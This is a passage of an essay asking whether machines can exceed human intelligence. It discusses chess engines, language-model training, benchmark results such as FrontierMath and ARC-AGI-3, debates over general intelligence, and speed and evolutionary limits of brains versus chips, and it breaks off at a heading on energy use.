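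Most of that work is unnecessary. Suppose the program has found one move that keeps the game level, and then finds that a second move would let the opponent win a rook. It can drop the second move immediately, because the opponent's other replies can't make that move better. Programmers call this shortcut alpha-beta pruning. If the program examines moves in the best possible order, pruning cuts the total to about 2 × 35⁶ positions, or 3.7 billion, which would take Deep Blue 18 seconds. No program orders its moves perfectly, but Deep Blue had about three minutes per move. It scored positions on some 8,000 features, such as the safety of the king, and grandmasters helped its builders tune them.

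Kasparov could not have played this way, because a person can examine a few positions a second at most. In the 1940s the psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud while choosing a move. Grandmasters looked at better positions than weaker experts did, but not many more of them. William Chase and Herbert Simon found a likely reason in 1973, when they showed people chess positions for five seconds and asked them to rebuild each one from memory. If the position came from a real game, a master could place about 16 pieces correctly and a beginner about four. When the pieces were arranged at random, the master did no better than the beginner. Much of a master's skill therefore seems to lie in recognising patterns from earlier games.

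Despite this difference, Deep Blue's moves could look like a grandmaster's. In the second game of the 1997 match, it passed up a chance to win pawns and instead made a quiet bishop move that left Kasparov with no counterplay. Kasparov found this so unlike a computer that he suspected a human had helped. IBM denied it and later published the machine's logs.

Other programs have since played well with far less searching. In 2018 DeepMind described AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, given only the rules. In a thousand games against the chess program Stockfish, it won 155 and lost six, while examining about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million. In 2024 DeepMind researchers trained a network that judges each legal move without looking any further ahead, and it reached grandmaster strength in fast online games. It still depended on search indirectly, because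 it had learned from positions that Stockfish had scored by searching. Machines have now reached grandmaster strength both through heavy calculation and through something closer to Kasparov's quick judgement.

Chess has fixed rules, a board both players can see, and a clear winner. Nobody can write down the rules for work such as translation or research, so success at chess doesn't show whether a mechanism different from the brain's could do that work.

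### How a language model learns

A large language model is a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Given a stretch of text, it calculates a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Developers train it roughly as follows.

1. They start with random weights and run the model on a passage of text. At each point they calculate the loss, $L = -\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.2 and "Paris" came next, the loss is 1.61. At 0.9 it would be only 0.11.
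2. A method called backpropagation works out how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. The computer then adjusts every weight by the rule $w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\partial L/\partial w$, where $w$ is the weight and $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of the step. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.
3. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings. They also give it problems in mathematics and programming whose answers a computer can check, and adjust the weights to make successful lines of reasoning more likely.

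The loss is the logarithmic score used to grade forecasters, with its sign reversed, so the first two steps train a predictor. A system that has learned some chemistry will predict a chemistry textbook better than one that has not, so training gives the model knowledge that nobody entered by hand.

Developers usually stop changing a model's weights once training ends, so a conversation doesn't alter them, whereas a brain changes its connections as it works. The model can use information from the conversation only while the text, or notes on it, is still in its input.

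The parts of an artificial neural network are also much more uniform than the brain's. Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and applies a simple function. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* contrasts this with a maggot neuron that has 130 inputs and 200 outputs and only signals how far the body has stretched. Brains also use neuromodulators, slow-acting chemicals that spread widely and change how whole regions behave. The neurobiologist Mac Shine told the magazine that "you would have no idea where to put that in a neural network".

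Language models also train on far more text than a person could read. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would read about three billion words in 70 years. Ten trillion words, a modest amount for a recent model, would take that reader more than 3,000 lifetimes.

Some neuroscientists think these differences hold the machines back. Srikanth Ramaswamy told Quanta Magazine that artificial networks have "no way to reason" as a brain does, and that biological detail could help give them one. His group found that networks learned better when their artificial neurons fired at different rates. But he adds this detail as equations in software and says it doesn't require chemistry, so he is recommending the brain's organisation, not its material. Brains and artificial networks may also work more alike than their components suggest. Ev Fedorenko's group at the Massachusetts Institute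 of Technology found that they process sentences in similar ways.

### Research mathematics and unfamiliar games

Under premise 1, whether such a system can reason depends on what it can do. Two recent tests are useful here because they were very hard for machines when first introduced.

FrontierMath consists of original problems that professional mathematicians wrote and checked. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days. A model can reason at length and run programs, and must submit an answer that a computer can check, often a whole number. When Tier 4, the hardest set, came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports 13 per cent for GPT-5 Pro, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38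 per cent for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, a figure that Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don’t Tell the Whole Story* also reports.

These scores make the improvement look faster than it was, because in June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed seven others. Even a perfect mathematician might have lost marks on those 19 problems, so the earlier scores were probably too low.

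A bigger worry is that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, along with their solutions. But this can't explain much of Astra's result. After the removals, 41 private problems were left, and Astra solved 40 of them (97.6 per cent). Unless OpenAI has gained more access since, it had never seen at least 13 of the 41, and Astra missed at most one of those. GPT-5.4 Pro had done better on the problems OpenAI could not see than on the ones it could.

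ARC-AGI-3 tests almost the opposite skill, since it requires no expert knowledge. A player gets a small turn-based game with no instructions and has to find out by experiment what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says that people can solve every game. The best model in March 2026 scored 0.50 per cent. Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September with ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves.

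Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a second harness. The standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes for itself, while the second also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long histories. Memory matters a great deal in these games. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the second harness even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". The outlet also admits that its launch coverage compared the 99.9 per cent with an older model's 7.8 per cent on the standard harness, which made the jump look bigger than it was.

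The 62.7 per cent figure is fairer for comparing models with each other, because every company's model gets the same harness. But there is a good case for using the higher figure to compare Astra with people, because human players also remember what they were thinking a moment ago and don't have to reconstruct it from written notes.

With the second harness, Astra also learned the games quickly. It used fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels, though ARC Prize had expected people to keep an advantage here. ARC Prize found that Astra played in a way few people would, turning the coloured shapes on the screen into a private shorthand and planning its moves in entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2".

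Biology is therefore not necessary for a good deal of expert-level work, or for working out the rules of a simple unfamiliar world. Language models do depend on people in one sense, because they learned from text that people wrote, just as trucks depend on the people who designed them. But a finished model does its mathematics on chips, and AlphaZero shows that in at least one field a machine can surpass people without studying anything they have done.

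### Where the machines still fall short

FrontierMath problems have known answers, and mathematicians had already made the problems precise. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) is a harder test, made up of 68 open problems chosen for interest and difficulty from the hundreds associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Astra solved two of the 68, or 3 per cent, with a budget of 300 dollars per problem. This shows the limits of a score of 97.6, but it doesn't put Astra below human mathematicians, because none of them had solved those problems either.

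Work without a precise question would be a better test of how far machines still lag behind people. ARC-AGI-3 does not test this kind of work. ARC Prize says its games have closed-ended goals and lack the open-endedness of the real world, and it is still working out how to test open-ended innovation. Many users have the impression that machines are better at carrying out a plan than at judging whether it was worth carrying out, though this is weak evidence.

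Long tasks cause trouble too, because small risks add up. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that an AI agent's chance of success may fall with the length of the task like this:

$$p(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

- $p(t)$ is the chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person time $t$.
- $h$ is the length of task that the agent completes half the time.

If $h$ is 16 hours, the agent succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about five hours, but 99 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 14 minutes. The formula was roughly right for one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the research group METR tested in 2025. It completed half of the software tasks that take a person about an hour, and 80 per cent of those that take about 15 minutes, while the formula predicts 19 minutes. Newer models manage far longer tasks, but for an employer who needs near-certainty, a system's useful range will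 always be much shorter than the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord noticed that people's success seemed to fall more slowly as tasks got longer, perhaps because people are better at catching their own mistakes.

Models also state falsehoods confidently, a fault that developers call hallucination. One test of factual knowledge is scored from −100 to 100, with a point added for each right answer, a point taken away for each wrong one and nothing for "I don't know". Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that the best model scored 54. A model could score 54 by answering 77 out of 100 questions correctly and 23 wrongly, or by answering 54 correctly and declining the rest. The second model would be much safer to rely on, even though it would know less.

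The most striking gap is in learning from data, since a child becomes fluent on perhaps a hundred-thousandth as many words as a large language model is trained on. Part of the gap depends on what the model has to learn. Since 2023, a contest called BabyLM has challenged researchers to train language models on no more than 100 million words, and its best entries have handled English grammar about as well as some models trained on far more. So large models probably need most of their trillions of words to learn about the world and to gain skills such as programming, which young children don't have.

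The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues don't think the gap matters. In a passage that a reader quotes under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they argue that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took a year. This is right about a finished skill, but less convincing for jobs where the skill keeps changing or there are only a few examples to learn from. A doctor facing a new disease, for example, can't wait until a trillion words have been written about it. ARC-AGI-3 tests a small version of this problem, and Astra's results suggest that a model whose training was very wasteful can still learn some new things quickly. But the games in the test are tiny and fully predictable, and nobody has shown that such a model can learn a new profession quickly.

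None of these shortfalls suggests that machines lack something only biology can provide. Larger models and more training might remove them, but the recent gains don't show that they will, and progress might stop until somebody has a new idea.

### Whether there is one thing to exceed

Kelly, who denies that intelligences fall on a single scale, also argues in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* that every design involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything can't match specialised ones. He says AIs will beat people in many dimensions, but "no one entity will do all we do better". He compares this with physical strength. After two centuries of industry, machines as a class can outrun, outlift and outcut any person, yet no one machine beats an average person at everything.

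A truck has one body and cannot become a crane or a boat, but a computer can run a chess program one minute and a translator the next. It can also hold many specialised programs and pass each task to the right one. In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson imagines a nineteenth-century sceptic who asks why anyone would expect a single device to play music, send messages, keep a calendar and do difficult calculations. The sceptic would have been right that each was a hard problem, but one machine can now do them all.

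*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* replies to Kelly and to the writer Erik Hoel, who makes the point about trade-offs with the "no free lunch" principle. In its mathematical form, the principle is that every method does equally well on average over all possible problems. For example, suppose we have to guess the third digit of a string of three 0s and 1s after seeing the first two. There are eight such strings, and any fixed rule for guessing is right for exactly four of them, so no rule is better than another if all eight strings are equally likely. In the real world, some patterns are much more common than others, so one method can be better than another at nearly everything people care about.

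The essay adds that a general system only has to beat people, not every specialist, and that human brains spend a lot of their capacity on keeping a body alive and getting along with a group. It also observes that people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, which would be unusual if trade-offs were strict.

The common factor behind this correlation is called *g*, or general intelligence. The psychologist Steven Pinker accepts that *g* is a sound measure of differences between people, but in the statement that Aaronson published he calls it "completely irrelevant to AI". He compares it with the overall score in the pentathlon. Good swimmers may tend to be good fencers, but that doesn't explain how bodies work or give any reason to expect a "superathlete". He likens "superintelligence" to "superpower" in comic books. Engineers have built machines that fly and machines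 that see X-rays, but each uses its own technology, and no single advanced physiology provides all of Superman's abilities.

Pinker is right that *g* can't be extended to machines. If it measures the general health of a brain, as he suspects, then we can't infer anything about software from the correlation between people's scores on different mental tests. But the claim that machines can exceed people doesn't depend on *g*. A machine, or a collection of machines, only has to do better at every task on a list. Aaronson makes a similar reply when he asks what happens once devices can do everything important that people do, and do it much better.

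Pinker's practical answer is that even one item on the list can be very hard. His example was driving, which he expected to take years more, if not decades. By 2025 Waymo was giving hundreds of thousands of paid driverless rides a week, so he was too pessimistic about the date. But Waymo had spent more than fifteen years on that one problem, which supports his view that progress comes from work on particular tasks. Language models are the best evidence against that view, because the same network writes programs, translates and proves theorems. Even so, developers now train them on many of those skills separately.

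*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* raises a more serious doubt about whether machines will ever outperform people at every task. It calls human thinking "familiar" and machine thinking "strange", meaning that machines produce brilliant results but also make mistakes hardly any person would make. It predicts that people will keep an advantage at some things as long as machines have a different architecture.

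In 2022, for example, a team of researchers trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. It found that KataGo misjudged large groups of stones arranged in a ring. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong amateur, learned to exploit this and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help. People have similar blind spots, such as optical illusions, and the paper rightly says that nobody takes those as proof of stupidity. But anyone who claims that machines exceed people at a task should say whether they mean on average or against an opponent who is looking for weaknesses.

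The prediction that people will always keep some advantage is less secure. A different mechanism is likely to make a machine's abilities uneven, but uneven abilities can still all exceed the human level. Particular gaps can also close quickly. The paper, written in February 2026, gives manual dexterity as an example of something that people find effortless and AI systems struggle with. Later that year PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that a Google DeepMind robotics model had sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 per cent success. This gap has narrowed but not closed, because sorting parts is a narrow job and one failure in 25 is a lot for a factory.

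Even compared with each other, the newest models have uneven strengths. In late October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on an index that combines nine tests, but *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) shows it leading on only four of them. It was one point ahead of the next model, so slightly different weights could have reversed the order. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has since overtaken it. Kelly's objection to a single ranking applies to indexes like this one.

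### Whether general intelligence is already here

Chen and his colleagues Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks started the current dispute early in 2026 with a comment in *Nature*, which argued that language models already have human-level general intelligence. Erika Johnson explains in an account for the University of California that they require a system to be strong across a range of fields, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning. They don't require perfection, mastery of everything or a humanlike way of thinking, because no person is perfect or has mastered everything either.

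They divide the evidence into three levels. The first is adequate conversation. In a 2025 experiment, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they picked the actual people. The second is expert work, such as gold-medal results in olympiads. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which they do not require because very few people achieve it. They say the best models have reached the first two levels.

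Philosophers who commented at Daily Nous were mostly unconvinced. Tim Maudlin used a look-up table like Block's to argue that behaviour can't settle the matter. When we see a person give good answers, we also know that a human brain produced them, and he thinks it is reasonable to use that knowledge. He rejects premise 1 but leaves open how well machines can perform. Daniel Story found an inconsistency in the definition. The four begin with a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, but when critics bring up tasks that need a body, the four call this demand a human-centred bias.

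*Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the comment slips from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which can mean something quite different. General intelligence can mean the opposite of narrow skill, in which case it comes in degrees and a dog has some. AGI usually refers to a threshold at or above the human level.

The argument intensified in September, when Astra came out and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, declared that "AGI has arrived". Huang has a commercial interest in that claim, because Nvidia sells the chips that such models run on. According to Entrepreneur, OpenAI itself did not call Astra AGI, and the business professor Ethan Mollick prefers the phrase "jagged AGI" for systems that are superhuman at some things and unreliable at others. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and says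 that Astra has not shown this. Jaeger denies that any algorithm could have general intelligence.

Much of this is a disagreement about which standard to use. If the standard is a typical individual answering questions in writing, Chen and his colleagues have a strong case. If it is everything that any person can learn to do, with no more practice than a person needs, nobody has shown that a machine meets it. The remaining factual dispute is about work such as running a long research project, learning an unfamiliar trade from a few examples, or recognizing a bad question. The capability claim is about mature artificial intelligence, so it could still be true even if every model of 2026 failed at all three.

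## Speed, size, copying and evolution: which limits of the brain are biological

The claim that machines could surpass people depends on premise 4, that the brain's limits come from its biology and history. These limits have separate causes, and engineers can avoid some much more easily than others.

### Nerve impulses and transistors

A neuron fires by letting charged atoms pass through ion channels, which are protein valves in its membrane. The channels need a millisecond or two to reset after each impulse, so few neurons can fire more than several hundred times a second, and most fire far less often. A transistor has no protein to reset and can switch billions of times a second.

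Signals also travel slowly in nerves. Thick, insulated nerve fibres carry impulses at up to about 100 metres per second, while thin, bare ones carry them at about one metre per second. At 10 metres per second, an impulse takes 15 milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimetres wide. Light in an optical fibre covers 3,000 kilometres in that time, so the parts of a machine spread across a continent could exchange signals about as quickly as the two sides of a brain.

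Evolution could not easily have made the fibres much better. According to Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, doubling a fibre's width doubles its energy use but makes its impulses only about 40 per cent faster. Thinner fibres would pack more tightly but produce more false impulses. Heat makes ion channels open at random, and a neuron is reliable only because it has many channels. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his colleagues calculated that in fibres less than about 150 to 200 nanometres wide, a single channel opening by accident can set off an impulse. The brain's thinnest fibres probably already produce about six false impulses a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100. Laughlin concludes that fibres in the brain's grey matter are close to a physical limit. This limit applies to fibres that use ion channels, which machines don't need.

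Chips also have noise and heat problems. In 2011 Scientific American warned that in transistors about 10 nanometres across, one misplaced boron atom could cause unpredictable behaviour. Manufacturers have largely avoided this by building transistors as thin fins that need little or no boron. They have had less success with heat, which is the main reason processors' clock speeds have risen only modestly since about 2005.

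### The 10,000-fold calculation

Yudkowsky and Soares turn the difference in switching speed into an estimate of how much faster a machine could think:

$$\frac{10^9}{100 \times 1{,}000} = 10{,}000$$

- $10^9$ is the number of times a transistor can switch in a second.
- $100$ is the number of times an unusually fast neuron fires in a second.
- $1{,}000$ is an allowance for the number of switchings, one after another, that it takes to do the work of one nerve impulse.

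A machine that thought 10,000 times faster than a person would get through 40 years of thinking in about 35 hours.

Imitating a neuron probably takes far more than 1,000 transistor operations, as some critics object, but the 1,000 in the formula counts only steps that must happen one after another, and any number of transistors can work at each step. Adding up 1,000 inputs, for example, takes 999 additions, but a chip with enough adding circuits can add the inputs in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, finishing in ten rounds. More complicated neurons therefore need more hardware, but not necessarily much more time.

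The figure of 100 impulses a second is less secure. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes it as the rate of the fastest neurons, but some inhibitory cells in the cortex can fire several hundred times a second. At 500 impulses a second, the speed-up falls to 2,000. Groups of neurons can also work with much finer timing than any one cell's firing rate suggests. For example, people can tell where a sound comes from when it reaches one ear only about ten microseconds before the other.

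Yudkowsky and Soares also acknowledge that their 1,000 steps cover the effect of an impulse but not the process that determines whether a neuron fires, although they would be surprised if that process needed well over a thousand more steps. They use the calculation to illustrate what is physically possible, with today's transistors as a lower bound, and not to predict what a full simulation of a neuron would take.

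### How fast language models run

The researcher Ege Erdil argues in the 2024 essay *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* that comparing transistors with neurons is a poor way to judge the speed of thought. A graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most AI, ticks about a billion times a second, but no useful work takes only one tick. On Nvidia's A100, fetching a number from the nearest memory takes about 30 ticks, and from the next nearest 200 to 350. A language model works mainly by multiplying large grids of numbers, and a multiplication that makes good use of the chip takes at least 100 microseconds. A model with 100 layers needs about 200 of these in a row for each token, which takes 20 milliseconds, or about 28 million ticks of the chip's clock. At that rate, the model processes 50 tokens a second.

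On these figures, the machine does 10,000 multiplications a second, one after another, while a fast neuron fires 100 times a second. If one layer's multiplication does roughly as much as one round of firing in a brain, which is only a guess, the machine is about 100 times faster.

Using more chips helps only up to a point. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, divides the time per token into the time chips spend exchanging results and the time they spend reading the model's weights from memory. When memory rather than arithmetic is the bottleneck, a simplified version of his formula is

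$$t = 2\,n\,k\,h\left(\sqrt{N} - 1\right) + \frac{M}{N B}$$

- $t$ is the time needed to produce one token.
- $N$ is the number of chips.
- $n$ is the number of layers in the model, and $k$ is the number of exchanges between chips in each layer, usually 4.
- $h$ is the time a message takes to pass from one chip to the next, about one microsecond.
- $M$ is the size of the model in bytes, and $B$ is the number of bytes each chip can read in a second.

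Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and 140 billion bytes of weights. On chips that each read 3.35 trillion bytes a second, it would produce about 90 tokens a second with four chips and about 236 with 26. Unless engineers connected the chips differently, 400 of them would produce only about 82, because they would spend nearly all their time waiting for messages. According to Erdil, the fastest service using ordinary Nvidia chips in 2024 ran this model at about 150 tokens a second.

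Other hardware can be much faster. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* cites a test in which a 70-billion-weight Llama model produced 1,500 tokens a second on a machine from Cerebras, a company whose giant chips keep the weights beside the circuits that use them. The essay lists other ways to save time, such as pruning the model and wiring its weights permanently into a chip. Its rough guess is that a programming task that took 1.5 seconds could eventually take about ten milliseconds.

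One engineer who replied to Erdil's essay proposed a separate multiplying circuit for every weight. A model with 175 billion weights would need about 310,000 times as many of these circuits as one H100 chip contains, and he estimated that it could run a million times faster than a brain. Erdil answered that a single chip with 10¹⁵ circuits, closer to the number of synapses in a brain, would cover about two square kilometres. Light would need several microseconds to cross it, so it could tick at most about 300,000 times a second. The engineer then suggested spreading the circuits over thousands of linked chips, but Erdil pointed out that signals would still take time to travel between them. Still, 300,000 ticks a second is 300 times the 1,000 a second that the engineer had assumed for the brain.

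A fast typist writes about one word a second, and a token is about three-quarters of an English word. A model that produces 50 tokens a second is nearly 40 times faster than the typist, and one that produces 1,500 is more than 1,000 times faster. But writing speed is a poor measure of thinking speed, because a reasoning model may write 30,000 tokens of hidden notes before it answers a hard question. That would take ten minutes at 50 tokens a second and 20 seconds at 1,500.

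Erdil also observes that machines' lead shrinks as tasks become more demanding. Computers multiply large numbers at least ten billion times faster than people, but their lead in writing text is far smaller. He therefore prefers to compare total computation, and on that measure he rates one H100 chip about equal to one brain. Machines can also be slower than people at tasks they do well. In 1997, chess programs on ordinary computers could match the best players only if they had far more time.

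The measured speeds are good evidence that machines can do some intellectual work tens to hundreds of times faster than people. Nobody has shown a 10,000-fold speed-up for work as difficult as research. The calculation by Yudkowsky and Soares shows only that switching speed doesn't rule out such a speed-up.

### The size of the skull and the length of a career

An adult brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms. The usual explanation for why it is no larger is that a baby's head has to fit through a pelvis that is also suited to walking upright. This can't be the whole explanation, because a newborn's brain is less than a third of its adult size and could in principle grow more after birth. Food also matters, because the brain is about 2 per cent of an adult's weight but uses about 20 per cent of the energy the body spends at rest. In a newborn, it uses about 65 per cent.

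A computer can fill a warehouse, but size alone does not make a brain or a computer more intelligent. A cow's brain is more than 100 times larger than a mouse's, but the cow is no smarter, according to Scientific American. As brains grow, the fibres between neurons get longer, so signals take more time to arrive. Larger brains devote more of their volume to wiring and divide into specialised regions with fewer long connections between them. Computers have the same problem, as in the Llama example, where 400 chips were slower than 26. Engineers can reduce the delay by using faster wiring or rearranging the machine, but they can't eliminate it.

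A person's working life is also short. Someone who works eight hours a day, 220 days a year, for 40 years works about 70,000 hours, which a machine running day and night would reach in eight years. People also spend about two decades growing up before that, and much of what they learn is lost when they die. A chip may wear out or become obsolete within a few years, but its owner can move a model's weights to a new one. However, a model whose weights never change becomes more out of date each year, while an experienced worker keeps learning.

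### Mortal and digital computation

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of artificial neural networks, explains why people can't pass on their skills in the same way. A brain learns by adjusting its own cells, and the same adjustments wouldn't work in another brain because its cells are different. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton (2023) calls computation that depends on the quirks of one piece of hardware "mortal", because the knowledge is lost when the hardware dies. One mortal computer can teach another only by giving it outputs to imitate, which Hinton calls slow and painful.

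A digital model's weights are numbers that work the same way on any suitable machine. Engineers can therefore run thousands of copies of the same model, and the copies can pool what they learn during training.

1. Every copy starts with the same weights and works on different data.
2. Each copy calculates how it would change its weights in response to its own data.
3. The computers average these changes and apply the result to every copy.

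As a result, every copy learns from data that only one of them has seen. Hinton says this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. In a podcast interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he says that copies with a trillion weights exchange about a trillion bits at a time. Stellar Moments, an unofficial summary of one of his lectures, reports his estimate that a sentence carries roughly 100 bits. At one sentence every three seconds, a person would need about 950 years of nonstop talking to convey a trillion bits.

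That comparison overstates the machines' advantage, because a trillion bits of weight changes contain far less than a trillion bits of useful knowledge. Averaging also has diminishing returns. If each copy's suggested change contains independent random errors, averaging 1,000 changes cuts the error only about 32-fold.

OhmyNews' *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* ("Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?") objects that Hinton makes it sound as if chatbots were constantly learning from each other, when a model's weights usually stay fixed while it serves the public. The article also notes that copies on different hardware may round numbers differently, and that one copy's data may raise a weight that another's would lower. The article is right about chatbots in public use, but Hinton's basic claim concerns training. Developers already successfully average changes across thousands of chips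 during training, despite rounding differences and conflicting changes.

Copying a model also multiplies its mistakes. A hospital that consulted a thousand copies of one model about a patient would not get a thousand independent opinions. Anyone who finds a way to fool one copy can probably fool them all.

Silicon chips can also be partly mortal in Hinton's sense, as were the ones Adrian Thompson evolved in the 1990s, some of which depended on the temperature of the room. Digital engineers avoid this by making every component behave like an on-off switch, which takes more energy and more precise manufacturing. *Mortal Computation* (2023) argues that mortal hardware "may be necessary" for artificial general intelligence. If it is, machines would lose much of their advantage in copying. Today's language models are no evidence for this, since they are entirely digital.

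### What natural selection could and could not do

Natural selection keeps a change that helps its bearers leave more descendants than the existing alternatives do. It cannot keep a change that would help only after several harmful steps. In mammals, for example, the nerve that controls most of the muscles of the voice box runs from the brain down into the chest, loops around a large artery and comes back up, because the artery and the voice box moved apart as necks lengthened. In a giraffe the detour is several metres long. An engineer would reroute the nerve, but evolution would have had to do so through small changes, each leaving a working animal. The biologist Heinrich Reichert told Scientific American that evolution has to work with parts that have existed for half a billion years, which he compared to building a battleship from modified airplane parts.

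Natural selection also favors a slightly larger brain only if it helps its owners raise more children than they lose because it needs more food and makes births more difficult. So brains should stop growing at the size where further growth would reduce the number of surviving children, which may be far below what physics allows. Selection did not favor the ability to prove theorems, because it did not help our ancestors raise more children, and most people today could easily afford the food for a slightly larger brain.

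The blog Technically Exists (2018) reaches a similar conclusion from the history of civilisation. Evolution usually raises intelligence slowly, while a species that is just clever enough can build a civilisation quickly. The first species to build one is therefore probably close to the minimum intelligence required, and that minimum is unlikely to be the maximum that physics allows. But modern humans existed for about 300,000 years before the first cities, so people may have been clever enough long before they had the climate, crops or numbers for a civilisation. We may therefore not be close to the minimum, but having built a civilisation is still no evidence that we are close to the maximum.

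Some evidence suggests that evolution has already found a good design for brains. The neurobiologist Gerhard Roth points out that honeybees, octopuses, crows and mammals have very different brains but use the same basic arrangement of circuits for vision, smell, navigation and memory. According to Scientific American, this suggests that little room may be left for improvement. Evolution has come close to physical limits elsewhere, too. For instance, rod cells in the human eye can respond to a single photon, the smallest possible amount of light. But evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to improve animals' vision in dim light, and only a few thousand to adapt brains to mathematics and science. Roth's observation is also about circuits made of neurons, so it cannot show that a design using other components would have the same limit.

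### What differences between people show

People have very similar brains, yet some are vastly better than others at mathematics or music. This seems to suggest that a few more small changes would produce a mind as far above Einstein as he was above the average person.

Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, disputes a related inference, that AI will pass quickly through the range of human ability because all human brains are so alike. Writing for AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, she imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look the same but have very different top speeds. The slow ones may simply be broken. Repairing them may be quick, but someone who can do that can't necessarily build a better rocket car than the best one in the yard. Likewise, the most able people may have less damaged copies of the same brain design rather than a better design.

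Harmful mutations could cause much of this damage. Suppose each child has on average one new mutation that slightly harms the brain, and natural selection removes 1 per cent of such mutations in each generation. The average number per person settles at 100 (1 ÷ 0.01), because selection then removes one mutation for each new one. The number varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 10, so some people have 80 and others 120. We would see this range of ability whether or not the design itself was easy to improve.

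Grace's objection is good, but it leaves some room for brains better than ours. In this example, nobody alive comes close to having no harmful mutations. If the mutations' effects added up, a person without any would be ten standard deviations above the average, far beyond anyone who has ever lived. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* reports a calculation by the physicist Stephen Hsu that genetic engineering could reach about a hundred standard deviations. The post first ridicules the claim, then takes it seriously. Both calculations are weak because genes that help separately might not help when combined in one brain. Breeders have sometimes gone well beyond the original range, as when selection at the University of Illinois raised the oil content of maize from about 5 per cent to about 20 per cent over a century. But thinking depends on many more interacting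 parts than oil content does.

How much human ability varies is a separate question from how far machines can surpass it. Slate Star Codex notes that chess programs took about 50 years to go from the level of the worst human players to that of the best, so human ability varies widely, at least in chess. The programs then kept improving and far surpassed the best players. Grace also thinks AI will probably go far beyond human abilities, but she doesn't think the similarity of human brains shows this.

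### Speed, number and quality of thought

Machines could surpass people by thinking faster, working in large numbers, or having better thoughts. The writer Vernor Vinge asked in 1993 whether a dog's mind running at very high speed for a thousand years would ever reach a human insight. It probably wouldn't, so extra speed does not necessarily produce better thoughts.

Running many copies of a model can sometimes make up for the lower quality of each attempt. If a model solves a certain kind of problem on one attempt in five, ten independent attempts give it an 89 per cent chance of solving the problem at least once (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89). But someone has to recognise the right answer, which is easier when the task is to write a computer program than when it is to devise a political strategy. Copies of the same model also tend to fail in the same way, so their attempts are not really independent.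 Extra copies do not help at all with problems that the model has no chance of solving.

The outside world also limits the benefit of speed. If a share $f$ of a project's time goes on thinking and a machine does the thinking $k$ times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/k}$$

If a drug company spends half its time thinking and half waiting for trials, thinking 10,000 times faster makes the project only about twice as fast. Better thinking could save more time by finding a way to run fewer trials. In a contest, though, even a small lead in speed can decide the outcome. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* describes a robot hand that wins at rock-paper-scissors because a fast camera detects the opponent's move before the opponent finishes making it.

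The evidence that machines can exceed the brain's limits is strongest for number, since companies already run many copies of the same model at once. The evidence for speed is good for writing and calculation but indirect for difficult, open-ended thought. The case for better thought rests partly on the evolutionary argument, which makes it unlikely that human intellect is the maximum but doesn't show how far it could be surpassed. Direct evidence comes from a few narrow fields, mainly board games, where AlphaZero beat Stockfish by judging positions better rather than by examining more of them.

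## Energy use and the limits set by physics

Running a model faster, or running more copies of it, takes more electricity. A human brain uses about 20 watts, and some critics of substrate independence think this efficiency depends on what brains are made of.

### Thagard's argument from energy

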